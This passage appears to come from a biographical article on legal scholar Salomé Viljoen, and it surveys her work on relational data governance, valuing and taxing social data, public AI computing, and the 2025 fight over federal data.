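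Viljoen therefore asks who sets the purposes and conditions of the collection, and whether the people affected take part as equals. Watercorp's customers can leave or, at best, get paid. They have no power over what the company does with the data or over their neighbours' decisions to sign up, which also affect them. That makes the scheme unjust even if every household has consented. Waterorg's structure allows for democratic representation, and the constitution limits what it may do to individuals. Cate and the residents of the dry districts can both make their case, and Waterorg has to weigh their claims against each other. Viljoen holds that if it gives them this recognition in practice, it may collect Cate's data even if she objects.

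Viljoen's example is persuasive partly because she made it an easy case. Waterorg has both the better purpose and the better form of government, so we cannot tell which one makes it preferable. A private utility under strict public control, or a public authority that neglected its poorest districts, would have been a harder test. Her most troubling cases also involve the FBI and ICE, which belong to an elected government. She says that most of the prominent American scandals over police technology involve private firms selling surveillance products, but the buyers were public bodies.

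She has an answer, because her standard requires more than majority rule. People must stand in relations of equality, and a data flow that helps to oppress a group fails that test even if most voters like it. She would also keep some individual rights, including a right not to be picked out from data meant to describe a population. But somebody has to decide when a relation is unequal, and a majority that favours the tattoo database will not readily agree that it oppresses Ben. Viljoen lists special concern for minority interests among the questions a democratic system must settle, but she does not settle it herself.

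Viljoen's practical models are only partial. Barcelona set up a civic trust to manage the city's data. The German Social Democrat Andrea Nahles proposed that technology companies' data pass to the public after a fixed number of years, just as a drug company's monopoly expires. Labour activists have begun to pool workers' records of wage theft and unsafe conditions. Statistical agencies such as the US Census Bureau already combine large-scale collection with strict limits on use. Viljoen is warier of private data trusts, which usually pool the rights of the people who supplied the data and so would represent Adam well but not Ben.

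### Reception

Waldman's Jotwell review appeared in February 2021, about nine months before the article. He counted nine comprehensive privacy proposals in Congress and 42 bills in 28 states between 2018 and 2020, and agreed with Viljoen that such laws could not reach the harms she described. He wrote that her account of how users unwittingly help manipulate everyone else had "already changed my understanding of privacy". His only criticism was of the long background section, for which he partly blamed law review editors. Jotwell's full name is *The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*, and Viljoen thanks Waldman for comments in her April draft, so the review is better evidence of her standing among privacy scholars than of how well her theory withstands criticism.

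A more mixed panel discussed her work on 8 April 2022, at the Vagts roundtable of the American Society of International Law. Hamilton introduced three discussants: Madhavi Sunder of Georgetown Law, Asaf Lubin of Indiana University's law school in Bloomington, and Kirk Nahra, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale who co-chairs its data and cybersecurity practices. The session took up a working paper by Viljoen, according to the American Society of International Law, whose abstract attributes the fragmented state of digital regulation to different ideas of how regulators, companies and users should relate to one another. Viljoen opened with the scale of the matter. People had produced about 94 zettabytes of data from the first computers to 2017, she said in *Remarks by Salomé Viljoen* (2023), and would probably exceed that in 2022 alone. (A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes.)

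Lubin was complimentary. *Remarks by Asaf Lubin* (2023), the published text, cites her article alongside a 1979 history of the balance of power by Alfred and Detlev Vagts and a framework for transatlantic data transfers that the United States and the European Union had announced two weeks before the meeting. Her theory is awkward to apply internationally. Waterorg's residents share a local government, but people in a horizontal data relation may live under different ones, and a model trained on data about Canadians can be used to classify Germans. Viljoen says in the article that democratic governance must identify the relevant "public", but her examples mostly stay within one city or country.

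The roundtable also included a defence of American privacy law. On this view, the law gives meaningful protection in many situations, and sometimes better protection than the GDPR. It often balances privacy against other goals that benefit both patients and industry, especially in health care, so it is a mistake to see only a contest between consumers and companies. Viljoen concedes part of this in her article, noting that federal health privacy law forbids certain uses of data outright and permits others without individual consent. But she adds that most contracts for sharing health data rely on patients' consent and on rules that allow wider use of data once it no longer identifies anyone. Removing names does little for Amy, because the firm that guesses her pregnancy needs only the pattern. Viljoen's complaint is that the people on whom others will use the data have no say in the balancing;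 she does not object to balancing itself.

### The Columbia years

Viljoen spent two years as an Academic Fellow at Columbia Law School, where Katharina Pistor teaches. She was already using Pistor's work before she arrived. In *The Code of Capital*, Pistor argues that an asset becomes capital when the law gives it the right protections. Viljoen applies this idea to the data companies hold. Contract and trade secrecy law protect that data much like capital, while privacy statutes treat it as a matter of consumer rights. Viljoen and Pistor had already appeared together in April 2021, with Viljoen's co-author Jake Goldenfein, at *Rethinking Data in the Platform World*, an online seminar on alternative forms of data governance hosted by an Australian research centre on automated decision-making.

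While at Columbia, she also published a 2022 essay in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* on what she called positive political theories of data governance. Viljoen treats a claim to data as a claim about how someone may exercise a power created by law. Legal rules then divide discretion over that power among different bodies. For Waterorg, this would mean asking who may order the collection, who may approve a new use and who may stop it. The usual debate is about a blunter choice, whether to let an activity become data or prevent it. Viljoen thinks her approach captures more of what is wrong with datafication and lets people make positive demands about how to govern with data.

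She had sounded more hopeful about the positive side when she spoke to Strickler while still at NYU and Cornell Tech. She told him that the conditions that make people free would require data infrastructure, and that she was betting people would contribute "if it's pitched to them that way". The *Yale Law Journal* article relies less on their goodwill, since a legitimate Waterorg could collect Cate's data even if the pitch failed.

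## Work at Michigan Law since the appointment

Viljoen was an assistant professor at Michigan by September 2023, when a draft of *Valuing Social Data* (Parsons and Viljoen 2023) listed her with that title. Michigan Law still listed her at the same rank in June 2026. She came to Michigan to teach privacy law and contracts, which she called "the bedrock of private law". Her teaching now also covers commercial surveillance and data governance.

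She told Michigan Law that she would keep writing about social data and the legal systems that structure it. She wanted to find out how law could make the use of this data less harmful and more beneficial, and she hoped to work with the university's computer scientists, engineers and public policy scholars.

Outside Michigan, she has kept a tie to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she was once a fellow. The center called her a faculty associate in October 2023, and Georgetown Law described that role as current in May 2025. Georgetown's privacy and technology centre lists her among its people without a title. The Knight First Amendment Institute has an author page for her, with a biography that mentions no post there.

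### Data that a company never sells

Viljoen and Amanda Parsons, a tax scholar at the University of Colorado, published *Valuing Social Data* in the *Columbia Law Review* in 2024. They were already presenting their joint work in 2022, while Viljoen was at Columbia. They distinguish two kinds of value in data about people. Exchange value is the price the data would fetch in a market. Prediction value is the data's usefulness for working out what people are like or will do next, and for acting on that knowledge.

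Their opening example reworks Amy's case from the *Yale Law Journal* article. A free pregnancy app called Pineapple promises never to sell any individual's data and makes its money by selling findings about its users as a group. Its clients combine the findings with records of television viewing, sleep and shopping to identify pregnant women who have never used the app. One client might send such a woman a coupon for nappies, while an employer's software might drop her from a list of candidates. The retailer Target did something similar when it trained a model on customers who had joined its baby registry and applied it to customers who had not.

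Pineapple sells something derived from its data, but many companies profit from data without selling anything derived from it. Square began by processing payments for shops, which showed it how much each shop sold and how often. It then started lending to small businesses, using those records to choose borrowers. Square earns money from the loans and never has to put a price on the data. The clothing company Shein tracks what shoppers search for and which pages they linger on, tries out products that seem to be gaining popularity, and places larger orders for the ones that do well. It can respond to a rise in a search term by putting a garment on sale in less than two weeks.

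Parsons and Viljoen call such routes from data to gain "scripts". In the first, a company turns prediction value directly into money by selling data or, more often, by charging advertisers extra to reach likely buyers. In the second, which Square and Shein follow, a company uses data to make money indirectly by cutting costs, raising sales or opening a new line of business. This can benefit everyone, as when a French hospital forecast emergency visits fifteen days ahead to plan its staffing, but it can also hurt people. Parsons and Viljoen cite research on delivery and ride-hailing companies that use bonus "challenges" and constantly changing pay to get drivers to work longer hours for less money.

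In the third script, a company uses data to gain power, whether or not it turns that power into profit. The clearest example is in *Towards a Legal Understanding of Social Data*, a summary Parsons and Viljoen published in October 2023. They wrote that Uber used location and user data to "grey out" its service around city halls and for civil servants in places where it was operating illegally. Meanwhile, drivers and riders got used to the service and became a constituency that would resist regulation.

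Parsons and Viljoen argue that this value turns into a price only slowly and incompletely, even in the company's shares. A dataset may become less useful as it ages or more useful when a company combines it with another, and several companies can use the same data at once for different purposes. The price in one sale is therefore a poor guide to what another holder could do with the data. They also think that a society may want predictions about something without wanting a market in it. For example, most people would refuse to put a price on hearts for transplant but would welcome better information about which hospitals need one.

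A more difficult objection is that much prediction value may be sales talk. The article acknowledges that companies exaggerate what their data can do, and cites Tim Hwang's comparison of behavioural advertising with the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. It answers that companies would be unlikely to spend so much on engineers, data centres and compliance staff for nothing, and that separating the two kinds of value helps regulators spot inflated claims. But companies would also spend heavily in a bubble, and regulators could not expose an inflated claim without a way to measure prediction value apart from price, which the article does not supply. The article calls for far more empirical research and leaves open whether data is the largest source of value in the digital economy.

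### Taxing growth without income

Tax law is based on exchange value. Companies pay tax on income measured in money, so a company that spends years gathering users and data at little or no profit may owe almost nothing while its power grows.

Parsons and Viljoen argue that a company gains when it can build up prediction value untaxed for years, even if it later makes a profit and pays tax, because in the meantime it uses its existing data to collect more. They compare this to a standard lesson from tax courses. If a company postpones $1 of tax for ten years and earns 7 per cent a year on the money, it ends up with $1 × 1.07¹⁰, or about $1.97, so it can pay the original dollar and keep 97 cents. A company that follows only the third script may never have a profit to tax.

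The international rules also create a problem over which country collects tax. Members of the League of Nations devised the system in the 1920s, and it is still largely in place. It generally lets the country where a business operates tax its profits and the country where an investor lives tax the gain on shares. The designers assumed that a company whose shares were rising would also be earning profits. Parsons and Viljoen imagine a company with millions of users in Argentina and no profit. Its Argentine users supply data that raises the share price, and Argentina pays for the roads and schools the company relies on. When an American investor sells the shares, only the United States collects tax.

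Several governments have proposed giving users' home countries a share of the tax because users help create the value. Critics reply that nobody can measure how much of a company's income comes from its users' data. Parsons and Viljoen agree that this is difficult, but they think the difficulty comes from trying to express prediction value as a price. They prefer proposals that avoid doing this, such as the legal scholar Omri Marian's proposal to tax data itself and a New York State Senate bill that would charge companies according to how many residents they collect data from.

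A head count is easy to administer, but it measures neither kind of value. A company with useless records on ten million people would pay more than one with revealing records on ten thousand. The argument about growth without profit also fits young companies better than Google or Meta, which make very large profits. The dispute over those two is mainly about which country may tax their profits. Parsons and Viljoen leave for later research the design of a tax that would redistribute prediction value.

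The tax scholar Adam Thimmesch reviewed the article in Jotwell in March 2025. He found the third script the most thought-provoking part and thought the authors had shown that this kind of power should be treated separately from the power of money. His 2016 article had called valuation perhaps the biggest barrier to taxing personal data, and the authors had cited it as an example of the thinking they wanted to change, so his praise carries some weight. But he does not test the theory against objections.

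### Privacy law and the demand for data

Privacy law has almost the opposite weakness. Its scholars have long understood that information gives power over people, but the law was not designed to regulate an industry that profits from that power. Its rules mostly depend on whether each person consented, and they become much stricter when data reaches the state.

Parsons and Viljoen illustrate this with a lawsuit over electric scooters. Los Angeles required companies such as Uber and Lime to share their scooters' locations so that the city could check that they served all neighbourhoods and complied with disability law. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the city under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The companies held the same data and, unlike the city, could easily link each trip to a rider's account, but the ACLU challenged only the transfer to the city.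 It could not have used the Fourth Amendment against Uber, because the amendment restrains only governments. This supports Parsons and Viljoen's complaint, which is more about the law than about the ACLU's choice of defendant.

They propose regulating companies' demand for data, an idea Viljoen had developed with Sebastian Benthall in their article on financial regulation. Stricter consent rules make data harder to obtain but don't change why companies want it. They borrow a comparison from the legal scholar Julie Cohen: rules on how farmers plant and harvest corn would do little to control a market in corn derivatives. A regulator focused on demand could require companies to apply for a licence and state their purposes in advance, or act against companies that hoard data mainly to impress investors. It could also make companies share data with outsiders who can check how the companies use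 it.

In 2024, Viljoen published *Researcher Access to Social Media Data* with Christopher Morten and Gabriel Nicholas, which draws lessons from the sharing of clinical trial data. They argue that a platform with complete control over access can block critical research and influence what scholars publish by choosing whom to admit. Viljoen had made a broader version of this argument in *Nature* in 2021.

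Parsons and Viljoen also reject the common view that companies collect too much data. They write that there is probably too much data about our taste in shoes and too little about local rainfall, because a shop can make money from shoe preferences more easily than anyone can from rainfall records. Under their definition, rainfall data counts as social data once somebody uses it to decide where people can safely live. This breadth makes the concept useful for analysis but hard to put in a statute, since no official could tell from the data alone whether the law applied. They acknowledge that "social data" could fail in legislation for some of the same reasons as "personal data".

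"Valuing Social Data" does not try to say when using prediction value is wrong, but it separates two objections that critics often treat as one. Some people object to putting a price on certain data, and the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 proposal to stop Meta making money from children's data seems to rest on that view. Others object to anyone having the predictive power at all, which would better explain why Boston banned the city's use of facial recognition in 2020.

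### Public computing for AI research

Viljoen's interest in public alternatives extended to artificial intelligence in December 2023, when she contributed to *Seven Reactions to Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Newman, Dubal and colleagues, 2023), a collection of responses that the LPE Project had requested from scholars. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, criticised the order for offering workers little beyond guidelines. Viljoen was more favourable about the part she discussed, a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme meant to give researchers outside industry computing power, data and tools that they could not otherwise afford.

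Viljoen thought independent research would make it possible to design AI for pressing social needs instead of for investors, but she worried about who would supply the computers. The programme's planners did not intend the government to own or run the whole system and expected "partner resource providers" to supply the services. Microsoft, Amazon and Google together had 65 per cent of the cloud computing market, so she considered it almost certain that the programme would have to buy from at least one of them. OpenAI had also started with a public mission, and its need for computing power had led it to Microsoft, which was to provide much of its $10 billion investment as time on Microsoft machines.

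The comparison is a little unfair to the programme. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and expected a return, but a government that rents computers is a customer and need not give its supplier any say over the research. Viljoen's concern is more convincing as one about capacity. If the state never builds its own machines, the companies whose dominance the programme was meant to offset will set the programme's costs and limits.

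### The fight over federal data

By 2025 Viljoen had turned to what a government can do with data it already holds. In *The Right Understands That All Governance Is Data Governance*, a May 2025 essay for the LPE Project's blog, she argued that the technology executives around President Trump had understood, as their opponents had not, that whoever controls the government's data systems can carry out a policy quickly, with few officials able to delay or question it. She therefore dismissed the stated goal of DOGE, Elon Musk's team in the federal government, of saving money. Its real aim, she wrote, was a centralised information system for an administration run by AI with few workers.

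Her main example is deportation. American immigration law already gives the president great power, and courts seldom interfere, so the main practical limit has been the difficulty of finding people. She cites reports that the data company Palantir was building a central database to locate immigrants. She also cites an agreement by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to share tax data with ICE, over which a senior IRS official resigned. The administration could also punish people through the records they depend on. By adding living immigrants to the Social Security Administration's file of the dead, it could cut them off from bank accounts, credit cards and state benefits.

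Viljoen points out that Congress had seen this danger before. In 1965 the Johnson administration proposed merging hundreds of federal databases into a National Data Bank, and the public reaction eventually led to the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits the sharing of personal records between agencies. When she wrote the essay, privacy laws were still keeping DOGE from full access to Social Security systems, although its staff had obtained direct access to the Treasury's payment system. A year earlier, she and Parsons had criticized privacy law for focusing too much on the state and too little on companies, while acknowledging that the threat from the state was serious.

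The second half of her argument concerns cuts to government data collection. The administration was cutting work on climate, drug use, mental health and maternal deaths while it combined records on individuals. Viljoen sees both as part of one strategy, because a government that stops measuring a problem is harder to hold to account for it, and private companies can then sell a replacement. She adds that misusing data makes it harder to collect later. Undocumented immigrants who pay tax have to trust the IRS with their addresses, and they have less reason to do so if the IRS gives those addresses to ICE.

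Her evidence is strongest on immigration, where she points to particular agreements and systems. It is weaker on motive, since cuts to climate data might come from hostility to climate policy or from cost-cutting rather than a plan to control information. Some of her other examples, such as using voter rolls to rig an election, are things that control of data would make possible, but she does not show anyone doing them. She was also writing roughly three months into the events, mostly from news reports.

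Viljoen ends the essay by criticising her own side, the left. She writes that it was right to go to court to stop DOGE, but doubts that the left's caution about building public capacity achieved much beyond "yet another rule over which to cry foul". She wants left-wing researchers to decide which information systems they would build afterwards.

### Work in progress

Viljoen set out the assumptions behind her work in the chapter *Social Data's Role in Law and Political Economy* (Viljoen, 2025). She describes three ways for legal scholars to approach data: as a commodity or form of value, as a social relation that people and institutions construct, and as a means of governing that is itself subject to law. She took the first approach in her work with Parsons, the second in her relational theory, and the third in the essay on federal data. She regards the three as different aspects of the same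 social processes and does not draw strict boundaries between them.

Two further projects address questions she had left open. According to Michigan Law, one develops a theory of socially beneficial uses of data and examines how public agencies gather, govern and use it. The other considers when turning social life into data is morally or legally wrong. Georgetown's page described both in the same words by May 2025, so she was already working on them when the essay on DOGE appeared. The IRS is now a harder case for the first project than Waterorg. Like Waterorg, it is a public authority that collects data for a purpose most people accept, but its agreement with ICE put that data to another use.
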